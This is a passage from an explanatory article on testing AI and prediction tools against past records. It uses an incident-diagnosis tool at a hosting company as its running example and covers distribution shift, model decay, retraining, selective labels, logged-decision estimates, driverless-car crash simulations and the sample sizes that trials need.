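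- The same signal comes to mean something else (concept shift, also called concept drift). High memory use used to come before a crash. Then engineers add a cache that fills spare memory on purpose, and high memory use becomes normal.
- The data feed changes. An update to the monitoring software renames a field or switches its units, and the tool misreads servers that are behaving as they always did.

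Hospitals provide a clear example of the last kind. In October 2015, American hospitals moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* tested a model trained on patients through 2013. Its AUROC for heart failure and stroke fell gradually, then dropped rapidly between October and December 2015. Patients' health is very unlikely to have changed that much in three months.

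A tool's results can also depend on how much data it receives per run. Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, tested programs that look for abnormal behavior in server measurements. One had an F1 score of 0.82 when it received the whole test period at once and 0.05 when it received one day at a time.

### Rankings that survive while probabilities go wrong

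A change in how common an outcome is can leave a tool's ranking of cases intact but make its probabilities wrong. Suppose 10% of servers fail, so the odds of failure for a server picked at random are 1 to 9. If a model gives one server a 50% risk, or odds of 1 to 1, the evidence about that server must have multiplied the odds by 9. If the failure rate then drops to 5%, the odds start at 1 to 19, and the same evidence raises them to 9 to 19, a risk of 32%, but the model still gives 50%.

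Every server's predicted odds of failure are too high by the same factor, about 2.1, so the servers' ranking and the AUROC don't change. Engineers can correct the probabilities by dividing the odds by 2.1. This works only if failing servers and healthy servers each look the way they did before.

Concept shift usually damages the ranking. For example, if high memory use no longer signals failure, a model that still treats it as a warning will rank healthy servers above failing ones. A change in the mix of cases can raise or lower the AUROC, and a change in the data feed may damage the ranking, the probabilities or both.

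Van Calster and colleagues describe several models of kidney injury that researchers built on patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested on patients up to 2012. The AUROCs stayed around 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, overestimated them by a growing margin in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, its average prediction was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Patients apparently had more risk factors than before, but care had probably improved. A single correction in 2001 would soon have been out of date.

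How much wrong probabilities matter depends on how staff use the tool. They do little harm if engineers only work down a list of servers, starting with the riskiest. But if the tool raises an alarm above a fixed cut-off, or answers only when it is at least 90% confident, as Microsoft's security assistant does, the number of alarms or answers changes even if nobody adjusts the settings.

### How fast do scores fall?

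Li and colleagues used the records of 1.1 million patients in England to predict who would develop heart failure, stroke or coronary heart disease within five years. They trained seven models on patients who entered the study up to 2000 and tested them on those who entered in each year to 2010. Every model's AUROC fell as the gap between training and testing grew, and it fell more for heart failure and stroke than for coronary heart disease. The AUROC of the most complex model, which uses a patient's whole medical history in order, fell more than that of the simple formulas doctors use, though it was still the highest at the end. Most of the inputs had changed little, so the researchers suspect concept shift, a change in how the inputs relate to the diseases.

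Li and colleagues then retrained the models each year on newer patients. The AUROCs now varied by less than 2% from year to year, but calibration barely improved, especially for heart failure, whose frequency had changed the most. They conclude that updating corrects for concept shift but not for a change in how common the outcome is. The five-year wait to learn whether a patient develops one of these diseases probably made this worse, because a model tested on patients from 2005 had been trained only on those who entered before 2000. The hosting company usually knows the cause of an outage within days, so it could correct its tools much sooner.

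Other hospital models have lasted well. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), a study led by the software company Dedalus HealthCare, covers models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. The team trained them on earlier years and tested them on later ones up to 2021, which includes the first two years of the pandemic. No AUROC changed significantly from one year to another. (All of them were about 0.90 or higher, partly because the team scored patients at the end of their stay, when the records are fullest.)

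Staff at one of the hospitals would still have seen more alerts. The sepsis model there would have flagged 119 of every 1,000 patients in 2018 and 172 in 2021, while the number with sepsis stayed at about 17. The researchers link the rise, which began before the pandemic, to patients' records getting longer. Records also got longer at the other hospital, but its alert rate didn't rise. In a cost-benefit analysis, the researchers found no significant loss of usefulness at either hospital. They also note that elsewhere, a sepsis model's alerts more than doubled during the pandemic and the hospital switched it off.

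Performance can fall further over a longer gap. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010, on those from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed about one more case and raised seven more false alarms than its original results implied.

### Malware and a measure of decay

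Scores fall much faster when somebody is trying to defeat the tool. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, to test programs that detect malicious apps. Under cross-validation, which splits the apps at random into ten parts and tests a detector on each part after training it on the other nine, the well-known detector Drebin had an F1 of 0.91 and another, MaMaDroid, had 0.83. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, Drebin's F1 fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32. MaMaDroid's developers had reported an F1 of up to 0.99, on data in which 86% of the apps were malicious.

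To compare detectors that decay at different speeds, Pendlebury and colleagues defined the area under time, or AUT. If f(x₁) to f(x_N) are a detector's scores in N successive months,

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})] / 2, with k running from 1 to N − 1.

The formula averages the scores of each pair of neighboring months, then averages the results. A detector with monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 has pair averages of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, so its AUT is 0.70. A detector with a perfect score every month has an AUT of 1.

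A detector that scores 0.70 every month has the same AUT as the one in the example, but a company that can retrain every month should prefer the one that starts at 0.9. In the experiment, a deep-learning detector had the best AUT over 24 months, 0.64 against Drebin's 0.58, but Drebin was better for the first few months. In an extended version of the study, also called *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps and tested over four years instead of two. This time Drebin did better, with an F1 of 0.47 against 0.36 for the deep-learning detector. They also used a new sample and fewer inputs, so the longer period may not be the only reason.

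The hosting company should therefore expect its replays of break-ins and fraud to go out of date sooner than its replays of ordinary outages.

### Do language models age too?

A language model doesn't change after its developers finish training it, but the world it has to deal with does. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, October 2026) reports how 19 open models did on 12 collections of dated tasks, such as classifying patents and matching court cases. Recent scores predicted the next ones best. Forecasting a model's score for the coming year from the latest year alone gave an average error about a third smaller than averaging all the earlier years. With monthly scores, the error was about a fifth smaller. The error grew steadily with the age of the test cases, and the very large errors grew the most.

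Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, did better on questions about more recent news but worse at predicting the citations in more recent scientific papers. Some pairs of models also switched rank from one period to another. The researchers' forecasts picked a model more than two points worse than the best available about half as often when their methods took dates into account.

More capable models don't necessarily stay accurate for longer. *FreshBench*, a test built from articles and papers with known publication dates, found that newer models often declined faster on material from after their release, according to *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on answering legal questions. Edits to familiar documents can also lower a model's accuracy. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested eight models on Wikipedia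 passages that people had since rewritten. The models generally understood a passage less well the further it had moved from the version in their training data, while human readers' accuracy stayed fairly stable.

At least one result is reassuring for tools that search technical documents. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compared two snapshots of the code and documentation used to answer 203 programming questions. The later snapshot, from October 2025, still supported answers to 202 of them, and search systems that ranked well on one snapshot also ranked well on the other.

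### What retraining gains in IT operations

The group that measured how random splits affect predictions of computer failures also studied how to keep such models up to date. In *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2023) used the Google and Backblaze data again, this time with three years of Backblaze records, and added eight weeks of jobs from Alibaba. They trained models on the first half of each data set and tested them on the second half, either leaving them unchanged or retraining them at regular intervals on a moving window of recent data.

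| Data | Model | AUROC, never updated | AUROC, retrained regularly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google jobs | Random forest | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Backblaze drives | Random forest | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Backblaze drives | Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Alibaba jobs | Random forest | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Retraining helped every type of model, but some much more than others. Retraining only after a statistical test had detected a change often worked about as well, with less effort. *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) found much the same for the bank ING's forecasts of the computing power it would need, except where the data changed quickly.

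A model's age was only a rough guide to how stale it was. The share of Google's jobs that failed varied between 0.5% and 3%, and it could differ more between neighboring days than between days weeks apart. This suggests that an older model may sometimes fit current conditions better than the newest one. *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by keeping every past version of each model. The best past version for each period, chosen with hindsight, beat the newest for three of the four types of model on the Google data and for all four on the Backblaze data. There was no significant difference on the Alibaba data, which had only four test weeks.

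Nobody has that hindsight when choosing a version. One usable rule is to pick whichever old version did best in the latest period. The version it picks beat the newest one in three of the eight Google and Backblaze comparisons, but usable rules in general still did worse than the choice made with hindsight.

These are small models that a company can retrain itself. A company that buys a language-model agent usually can't retrain it, but can update the agent's instructions and the past cases it looks up. The company can also keep the previous version available, since the newest isn't always the best.

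### How far back should the incidents go?

A longer window contains more outages, which reduces the effect of chance, but older outages resemble current ones less. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when the hosting company uses its average replay score to forecast next year's success rate. The assumptions are 100 outages a year and a success rate near 70% that falls steadily from older outages to newer ones.

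| Window | No change | Falls 2 points a year | Falls 5 points a year | Falls 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (50 outages) | 6.5 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 9.9 |
| 1 year (100) | 4.6 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| 2 years (200) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 15.3 |
| 4 years (400) | 2.3 | 5.5 | 12.7 | 25.1 |

The best window shrinks from four years to six months as the decline gets faster. A one-year window is always close to the best in this table, whereas a four-year window works very well if nothing changes but very badly when there is a lot of change.

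A long window is more useful when the aim is to find weaknesses. A type of outage that occurs on average once every two years has about a 39% chance of appearing in one year of records and an 86% chance of appearing in four. The company could therefore estimate its success rate from the last year and search the whole file for types of outage that the tool can't handle, leaving out faults in systems it has since retired. Even the whole file will lack some types of outage that haven't happened yet.

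Training only on recent data helped in some experiments and hurt in another. Thomas and colleagues trained a language model to identify the kind of weakness behind software vulnerabilities. Its accuracy in the next year was 2.6 points higher on average when its training examples all came from the latest year than when the same number came from all earlier years. In Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues' tests on Yahoo's internet traffic, one detector's F1 was 0.37 without updates, 0.42 when retrained on all the data and 0.46 when retrained on recent data only. Another detector's F1 fell from 0.25 to 0.19 when the old data was left out.

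### Plotting replay accuracy by date

The hosting company can check its own records for decay by running one fixed version of the tool on all 200 outages and plotting the success rate by the quarter in which each outage occurred. The plot should mark the model's training cutoff, any large change to the company's systems, and any change in how engineers write up causes. A sudden drop right after a database migration is easier to explain than a slow decline.

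With only 25 outages a quarter, each quarter's success rate is very uncertain. Fitting a straight line through all eight quarters reduces the uncertainty, but at a success rate around 75%, the margin of error on the total change from the first quarter to the last is still about 18 points. A fall from 85% to 65% would be barely distinguishable from chance, and the company couldn't tell a fall of 5 points a year from no change. It therefore can't tell from these results which column of the table above applies, and has to judge partly from how much its systems have changed.

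A real downward slope can also have several causes besides a tool that suits the old systems better than the new ones:

- The outages may have become harder for any tool, and for engineers too.
- The model may have read about some of the older outages during training.
- Engineers may have tidied up the older snapshots more thoroughly.
- Recent reports may describe causes more exactly, which makes the scoring stricter.

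Running a second, unrelated tool on the same outages helps to separate these explanations. If both tools' scores decline equally, harder outages or stricter scoring are the likelier causes. In either case, the forecast for next year should come down, because the tool will still face those harder outages or that stricter scoring. If the model remembered older outages, the results from recent quarters are the reliable ones, and the decline is little help in predicting future performance.

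A flat line can also be misleading. Old outages may have lost some of their logs, which lowers their scores and can hide a decline. Their accepted answers can also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) checked five well-known sets of factual questions and found that between 24% and 64% of the questions whose answers change over time had outdated answers. A model lost marks for giving the current answer. A tool that reads today's documentation may likewise call a service by its new name, and a grader working from a 2024 report may mark that wrong.

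### When the vendor changes the model

The tool can change faster than the outages do. Many vendors build their products on another company's language model, and OpenAI released the four versions in its replay study within about seven months. When the vendor switches models, the hosting company's 75% applies only to the old version of the product. The new version may be better on average, but it can fail on different outages, and instructions that engineers tuned for the old model may not suit it.

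The company has to run the replay again, which takes little effort once the snapshots exist. The result can still be ambiguous. In the earlier example, the update failed on 14 outages that the old version had solved and solved 5 that it hadn't. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time, and random variation between runs makes it slightly more likely. The engineers should rerun both versions several times before rejecting the update.

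Each new model also tends to have a later training cutoff, which leaves fewer outages that it could not have seen in training. If 80 of the 200 outages happened after the old model's cutoff and the new model's cutoff is six months later, only about 30 remain. This matters mostly for outages that became public.

A company can't account for a model change it doesn't know about. It should record the exact model version and settings with every replay score, and ask the vendor for notice before each switch, with enough time to run the old and new versions side by side. If the vendor updates its product without notice, the company won't know which version its score applies to.

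## What can a replay not show because the tool was not acting at the time?

A company can rerun its replay for every new version of a tool, but the record of each outage shows only what happened with the fix the engineers chose. If the tool recommends or applies a different fix, the record has no outcome to score it on.

Suppose the hosting company looks at 100 outages in which its engineers began with one of two fixes. In 90 they restarted the service, which ended the outage in 63 cases (70%). In the other 10 they restored the previous version of the software (a rollback), which ended the outage in 8 cases (80%). A vendor offers a tool that always recommends a rollback. The company can score that advice only on the 10 outages in which engineers tried a rollback first, so the tool scores 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94%.

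That range allows only for chance. The larger problem is that the engineers rolled back when the cause was plain, such as when errors began a minute after a release, and a rollback would not fix an outage caused by a full disk. Suppose 20 of the 90 restarted outages also came from a release, and a rollback would have fixed 16 of those but only 7 of the other 70. The tool's true success rate over all 100 outages would then be 31%. Nobody can check this from the records, which are consistent with any rate from 8%, if a rollback would have failed in all 90, to 98%, if it would always have worked.

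The uncertainty shrinks as the tool agrees more with the staff. If a second tool recommends what the engineers did in 85 of the 100 outages, and 60 of those 85 outages ended, its success rate must be between 60% and 75%, because the outcomes of its other 15 recommendations are unknown. A replay therefore gives the strongest evidence about the tools that would least change what the staff do, and a company has the least reason to buy those tools.

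### Selective labels

Sometimes the earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave this problem its name, using bail as the main example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, and judges don't release people at random.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. Where the AI system was stricter than the loan officers, repayment records showed whether it was right to expect a default. Where it was more lenient, the company had made no loan, so there was no repayment record to compare with the system's advice.

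The 2017 paper proposes a partial remedy called contraction, which relies on some people being more lenient than others. The hosting company could apply it to security alerts, since it learns whether an alert was a real attack only if an analyst investigates. Suppose two analysts each receive 1,000 alerts, assigned by rota. One investigates 800 and finds 40 attacks, and the other investigates 500 and finds 30. The tool then discards the alerts it rates least suspicious from the first analyst's 800 until 500 remain. If those 500 include 36 of the 40 attacks, the tool has chosen better than the second analyst did with the same number of investigations. This comparison is fair only if the rota gave both analysts similar alerts. It also leaves out the 200 alerts that the first analyst did not investigate, where the tool might have found more attacks or flagged harmless alerts.

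A randomized trial can show more than a replay. Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose method is the subject of a commentary by D'Amour, show that if researchers randomly choose which cases come with AI advice, they can measure whether people decide better with it than without it, even though some outcomes remain unseen. For an AI system deciding alone, researchers can only calculate upper and lower limits on how well it would decide. The gap between the limits grows with the share of cases that the system would have approved and the staff refused. The method assumes that the outcome depends on what was decided, not on who or what decided it, and that one case doesn't affect another.

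### Estimating results from logged decisions

Companies that recommend news or products can get around missing outcomes because they can make some choices at random. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, tested a method for doing this on Yahoo's front page. For some visitors, Yahoo picked the main story at random from about 20 and recorded whether they clicked. To evaluate a new selection program, the team went through these records one by one and checked which story the program would have picked. They kept a record only if that story matched the one the visitor had seen.

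Because the original choice was random, the kept records are a fair sample of all visits, and their click rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate the program would have had live. This holds when visits are independent and the mix of visitors and stories is stable. The method discards about 19 of every 20 records, but Yahoo had some 40 million records from ten days in November 2009. The team also ran a selection program live over the same ten days, and its estimated click rates came very close to the real ones, for individual stories and for each day.

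Incident logs aren't random, but statisticians can sometimes correct for that with inverse-probability weighting. The estimated success rate is

V = (1/n) × Σ (m × y / p), summed over all n outages,

where m is 1 if the staff did what the tool would have done and 0 if they didn't, y is 1 if the outage ended and 0 if it didn't, and p is the probability that staff would take that action in an outage of that kind. Dividing by p gives more weight to actions that staff rarely took in such circumstances.

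Suppose 20 of the 100 outages came soon after a release. Engineers rolled back 8 of those, and 7 of the rollbacks worked. They rolled back only 2 of the other 80, and 1 worked. The probability of a rollback was therefore 8/20, or 0.4, in the first group and 2/80, or 0.025, in the second. Each success in the first group counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 outages, and the success in the second counts as 1/0.025 = 40. The estimated success rate is (7 × 2.5 + 40)/100, or 57.5%, compared with the raw 80%. But the estimate depends heavily on one outage. If the successful rollback in the second group had failed, the estimate would be 17.5%, and if both rollbacks in that group had worked, it would be 97.5%.

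The method has four conditions, and incident logs rarely meet them:

- Staff must have had some chance of taking every action the tool might recommend. If the hosting company's instructions tell engineers always to restart first, there are no rollbacks to give extra weight to.
- The company must know the probabilities. Yahoo set its own, but nobody writes down how likely an engineer was to roll back.
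- The records must include everything that affected both the choice and the outcome. An engineer may have rolled back because a colleague mentioned that the release looked risky, which no log contains.
- An action in one outage must not affect the next one. A restart that leaves the fault in place may cause the following week's outage.

Most outages also involve several decisions. If an outage requires six decisions and the staff would make the same choice as the tool half of the time at each, they would match on all six in one outage out of 64, or about three of the hosting company's 200.

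Discarding records also causes a problem for a tool that learns as it goes. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) notes that a news story stays active for a few hours to two days and gets fewer clicks as it ages. A program that sees one visit in 20 gets far fewer chances to learn about each story than it would live, and collecting more records doesn't help, because the new ones concern different stories.

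In *AI as an intervention*, Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) urge medical AI developers to make much more use of estimates from logged decisions, but warn that the assumptions behind those estimates may not hold. The hosting company could make its future logs more useful with little effort. When engineers consider two fixes equally good, they could toss a coin and record that they did. That wouldn't be acceptable where one fix might lose customers' data, and Li and colleagues concede that fully random choice may be unrealistic when the stakes are high.

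### When an agent leaves the recorded path

An AI agent can depart from the record with its first query, by running one that none of the engineers ran. If the company saved the answers to 90% of the queries an agent might make, an investigation of 15 queries has about a 21% chance of staying within the saved data. From the first gap onwards, the agent is investigating a somewhat different incident from the one that happened.

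Saving more logs reduces this problem, but no log shows what would have happened after the agent's actions. If the agent restarts the database at 2:50 in the replay, the recorded logs keep showing errors until the engineers' restart at 3:10. The agent concludes that its restart failed and looks elsewhere, although the restart might have ended the outage. A replay can also make the agent look better than it is. If the agent clears a harmless cache at 3:09, the errors in the log stop a minute later, and a careless scorer will credit the agent with the engineers' repair.

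A language model can generate the missing responses, as OpenAI's did for its coding agent, but then the outcome of the restart is an unverified prediction.

### Recorded and interactive simulation in driving

Developers of driverless cars have faced the same choice for years. In a recorded simulation, the other cars follow the paths they took on the day, whatever the car under test does. If it brakes two seconds earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind may drive into it, even though a real driver would probably have avoided the crash. In an interactive simulation, the other cars respond, but only as realistically as the developers have modeled human drivers.

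In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) tested Waymo's driverless taxi software on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Of 107 fatal crashes there between 2008 and 2017, 72 had enough documentation and met the team's other conditions. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing the client or the purpose. The team then put the software in the place of one driver at a time, for a total of 91 simulated roles.

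The software keeps to the speed limit, so if it replaced a speeding driver, it would reach the junction later and might miss the other car altogether. The team therefore shifted the software's starting point so that the two cars would collide if neither took evasive action. The other road user didn't respond in the simulation, which avoided having to model a person and is generally a cautious assumption because real drivers often brake. The team ran each case five times and reported the worst result.

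| Role the software took | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver whose unexpected move started the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver who had to respond | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The perfect score in the top row is partly to be expected, since many of those crashes began with a driver running a red light or drifting out of lane, which the software was built not to do. The 82% comes from the harder test and has an uncertainty range of about 67% to 91% from chance alone. In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind, once while it was waiting at a red light.

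Scanlon and colleagues warn against treating the results as a comprehensive estimate of safety. The reconstructions mostly left out other traffic, and the software avoided some crashes by small margins. More fundamentally, records of crashes by human drivers don't include crashes that only a driverless car would cause, or those in which people misread what such a car is about to do.

Waymo's cars have since driven far enough to partly check the simulations. Waymo reports that over about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. Junctions were the most common setting in the simulations. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles,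 Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

In both the road data and the simulations, the software is much safer than the average human driver in the settings the simulations covered. The road data can't confirm the 82% figure, because the software has changed since 2021 and fatal crashes are very rare. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that a direct test would take more than 10 billion miles of driving.

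In November 2026, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that California had called the cars an "imminent hazard". The crash simulations could not have predicted these incidents, because they left out roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour and roads that had changed too much since the crash to match Waymo's maps.

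For the hosting company, an interactive simulation would be a working copy of its service in which engineers recreate an old fault and let the tool act. This is the only way to see the effect of the tool's restart without risking the real service. However, a copy that carries a tenth of the normal traffic may recover from a restart that would have overloaded the real service.

### Predictions that change the outcome

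Once staff act on a tool's predictions, the outcomes change, and the tool's accuracy no longer shows whether it is helping. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises.

In one example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model to predict who will survive six months and treats only those patients. Patients with fast-growing tumors have a worse outlook, so they go untreated, even though their tumors respond better to radiotherapy.

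As an invented example, suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it treats everybody, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive six months, and the model's AUROC is 0.60. After the hospital stops treating the second group, only 20 of them survive, while the first group's results don't change. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, with an AUROC of 0.71, because the policy caused 20 more deaths in the second group.

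A useful tool can also appear less accurate once people act on its warnings. Suppose the hosting company's tool flags 100 servers, of which 50 would have failed. The engineers replace the disks and only 10 fail. The tool's warnings now appear to be right 10% of the time instead of 50%, because the replacements prevented 40 failures. A manager who looked only at accuracy might cancel the tool.

A second proof shows that a model is useless for deciding on treatment if it is perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it. If its probabilities match the outcomes at both times, the outcomes in each group of patients can't have changed. Either the doctors treated each group as they did before, or they changed treatment only where it made no difference.

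The proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no patient characteristic, a fixed cut-off, and a treatment that doctors had previously given to everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complex cases to later work. In their numerical experiments, harmful models kept or raised their AUROC without extreme treatment effects, with increases of more than 0.1 in some settings.

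This makes the performance gap harder to interpret. If the hosting company's risk model scores 0.80 in a replay and 0.70 after a year of use, the model may have been worse than the replay suggested, or the engineers may have used its warnings to prevent the failures that were easiest to predict. A silent trial avoids this ambiguity because nobody acts on the output, but for the same reason it can't show whether acting on the output would help. To find that out, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some caregivers access to a model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

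### Staff who learn from a hidden tool

Even a silent trial can affect staff if some of them see the output. At Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids), the nurse practitioner Mandy Rickard led the clinic for infants with swollen kidneys and also oversaw the blocked-kidney model. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes how she found she could anticipate how the model would classify an ultrasound while it was still in its silent phase. Over three years, the share of children she sent for an invasive scan fell from 80% to 58%.

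The research team calls this induced belief revision. It can come from collecting and labeling the data, or from repeatedly seeing a model's inputs and outputs. The team attributes the fall in scans to the clinician's exposure to the model, but the evidence is her record alone, with no comparison group, and other things may have changed over the three years.

The effect seems to have been good for patients, since fewer had an invasive test, but it is a problem for the trial because the people whose decisions supply the ground truth may have started to think like the model. If Rickard's referrals influenced which children had surgery, and the trial judged the model by who had surgery, the model's predictions would tend to match the outcomes more over time. The team recommends limiting clinicians' exposure to the model's predictions, especially when one person provides most of the care. The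 hosting company could do this by having somebody who isn't on call read the tool's hidden answers.

### Does a tool that only diagnoses avoid these problems?

If a tool only names causes, a replay can still test it, because the cause of an outage generally doesn't depend on what the engineers did afterwards. If a faulty release caused an outage, that remains true whether the engineers restarted the service or rolled back the release. The company can therefore score the tool's diagnosis on every outage with a confirmed cause, including those where the tool disagrees with the engineers.

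But staff decisions do affect which causes anyone confirms. Joshi and colleagues give the example of structural heart disease, which doctors diagnose with an ultrasound scan. AI models can look for signs of it in an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity that is about 20 times cheaper than the scan and 10 times more common. Researchers can check the models only on patients whose doctors also ordered the scan. The results may not carry over to other patients, including the undiagnosed ones a screening tool is meant to find.

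The hosting company's restarts have a similar effect. A restart clears the service's memory, which may have held the only evidence of the fault, and there is less pressure to investigate once the service is running again. If 40 of the 63 successful restarts ended without a confirmed cause, the company can't score the tool on them. And if an engineer wrote "network fault" without checking, a tool that correctly identifies the release as the cause will be marked wrong.

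Using the tool can also distort later replays. Some engineers who see its answer during an outage will copy it into the incident report without testing it. When the company replays that outage, the accepted cause will be the tool's own answer, and the same tool, or a newer version built on the same model, will probably match it.

A diagnosis also affects an outage only through what people do with it. Suppose the tool is right in 75% of outages and saves ten minutes each time, but a wrong answer has engineers investigating the wrong cause for 40 minutes. The tool then lengthens outages by 2.5 minutes on average. If a wrong answer delays engineers by only 20 minutes, the tool shortens outages by 2.5 minutes on average. The company can't learn from the replay how long the delay would be, because no engineer was acting on the tool's answers.

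## When is a replay strong enough to justify deployment?

Before the hosting company decides whether to switch on its diagnostic tool, it needs to correct the tool's 75% score. Suppose the engineers find that the tool's search index held written reviews of 40 of the 200 outages, and that the tool named the right cause in 38 of those 40. On the other 160, it was right 112 times, or 70%.

To remove the leak, it would be better to delete the reviews of the 40 outages from the index and rerun those outages. Leaving them out would be quicker, but engineers tend to write up the largest and strangest outages, so a test without them may be too easy. If the tool got 20 of the 40 right on the rerun, its score on all 200 would be 66%.

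The second correction is for the share of outages that are of new types. Of the 160 outages, 120 were of a type the company had seen before, and the tool solved 96 of them (80%). The other 40 were of new types when they happened, and it solved 16 (40%). The 70% is therefore a forecast for a year in which a quarter of the outages are of new types. The company is about to move to a new database and expects that share to be about half next year, so the forecast falls to 60%.

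The company then runs a three-month silent trial during the move. There are 50 outages, twice the usual number, and the tool identifies the right cause in 29.

| Test | Right answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded outages | 150 of 200 | 75% |
| Without the leaked outages | 112 of 160 | 70% |
| Adjusted for half new types | (forecast) | 60% |
| Silent trial | 29 of 50 | 58% |

### How many outages does a score need?

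The trial seems to confirm the forecast, but 50 outages are too few to do so precisely. The standard error of a success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of cases. For 29 successes in 50 outages, the standard error is 7 percentage points, and the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, is about 44% to 72%.

This simple formula fails on small samples. If a vendor's tool solved ten of 12 outages in a demonstration, the formula would give an interval of 62% to 104%. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating a separate standard error for each possible true rate and including every rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score. It gives 44% to 71% for the trial and 55% to 95% for the demonstration, so a tool that solves ten of 12 outages may have a true success rate only slightly above half.

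The 60% forecast is also uncertain, by about 8 points either way, because it is based on only 40 new-type outages and 120 familiar ones. Once the trial's own chance variation is added, any trial result between 44% and 76% would be consistent with the forecast. The trial is still evidence against the original score of 75%, which lies outside the trial's interval.

The engineers can learn a little more from the 50 outages by sorting them into new and familiar types. Suppose 27 were new and 23 familiar. At the replay's success rates of 40% on new types and 80% on familiar ones, the tool should have solved about 29, which it did. If only five had been new, the same rates would have predicted 38, and the match between the tool's 58% on these outages and its 60% in the replay would have been a coincidence.

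To find how many cases a given margin m needs, the formula can be turned round:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

| Margin either way | Outages needed if the tool is right 60% of the time | If it is right 90% of the time | Time to collect the 60% column at 100 outages a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 92 | 35 | 11 months |
| 7 points | 188 | 71 | 2 years |
| 5 points | 369 | 138 | 4 years |
| 3 points | 1,024 | 384 | 10 years |

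Few organizations can collect as many cases as the lower rows require, and by the time they had, the tool and their systems would both have changed. Most will have to limit themselves to decisions that a margin of 7 to 10 points can support.

For tools that score risk, the number of cases with the outcome matters more than the total. Van Calster and colleagues' rule of thumb of 100 to 200 such cases reflects how much chance can affect the result. Even if a model's probabilities are exactly right, with 100 infections the observed number can be anywhere from 18% below the prediction to 22% above it. With 200, the range is about 13% below to 15% above. A small hospital with 35 infections a year could see 39% more than such a model predicted. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise against a single rule for every model and show how to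 calculate the number of cases from the precision wanted for each measure.

### What to settle before looking at the score

To judge a score of 58%, a company needs to compare it with something, most obviously its own engineers' performance. Their first theory about each outage is usually in the chat log. Suppose the tool and the engineers were both right in 22 of the 50 trial outages, only the tool in 7, only the engineers in 8, and neither in 13. The totals, 29 for the tool and 30 for the engineers, are too close to show which is better. The tool could have added a correct answer in at most 7 outages, and the engineers would have had to deal with its wrong answers in 21.

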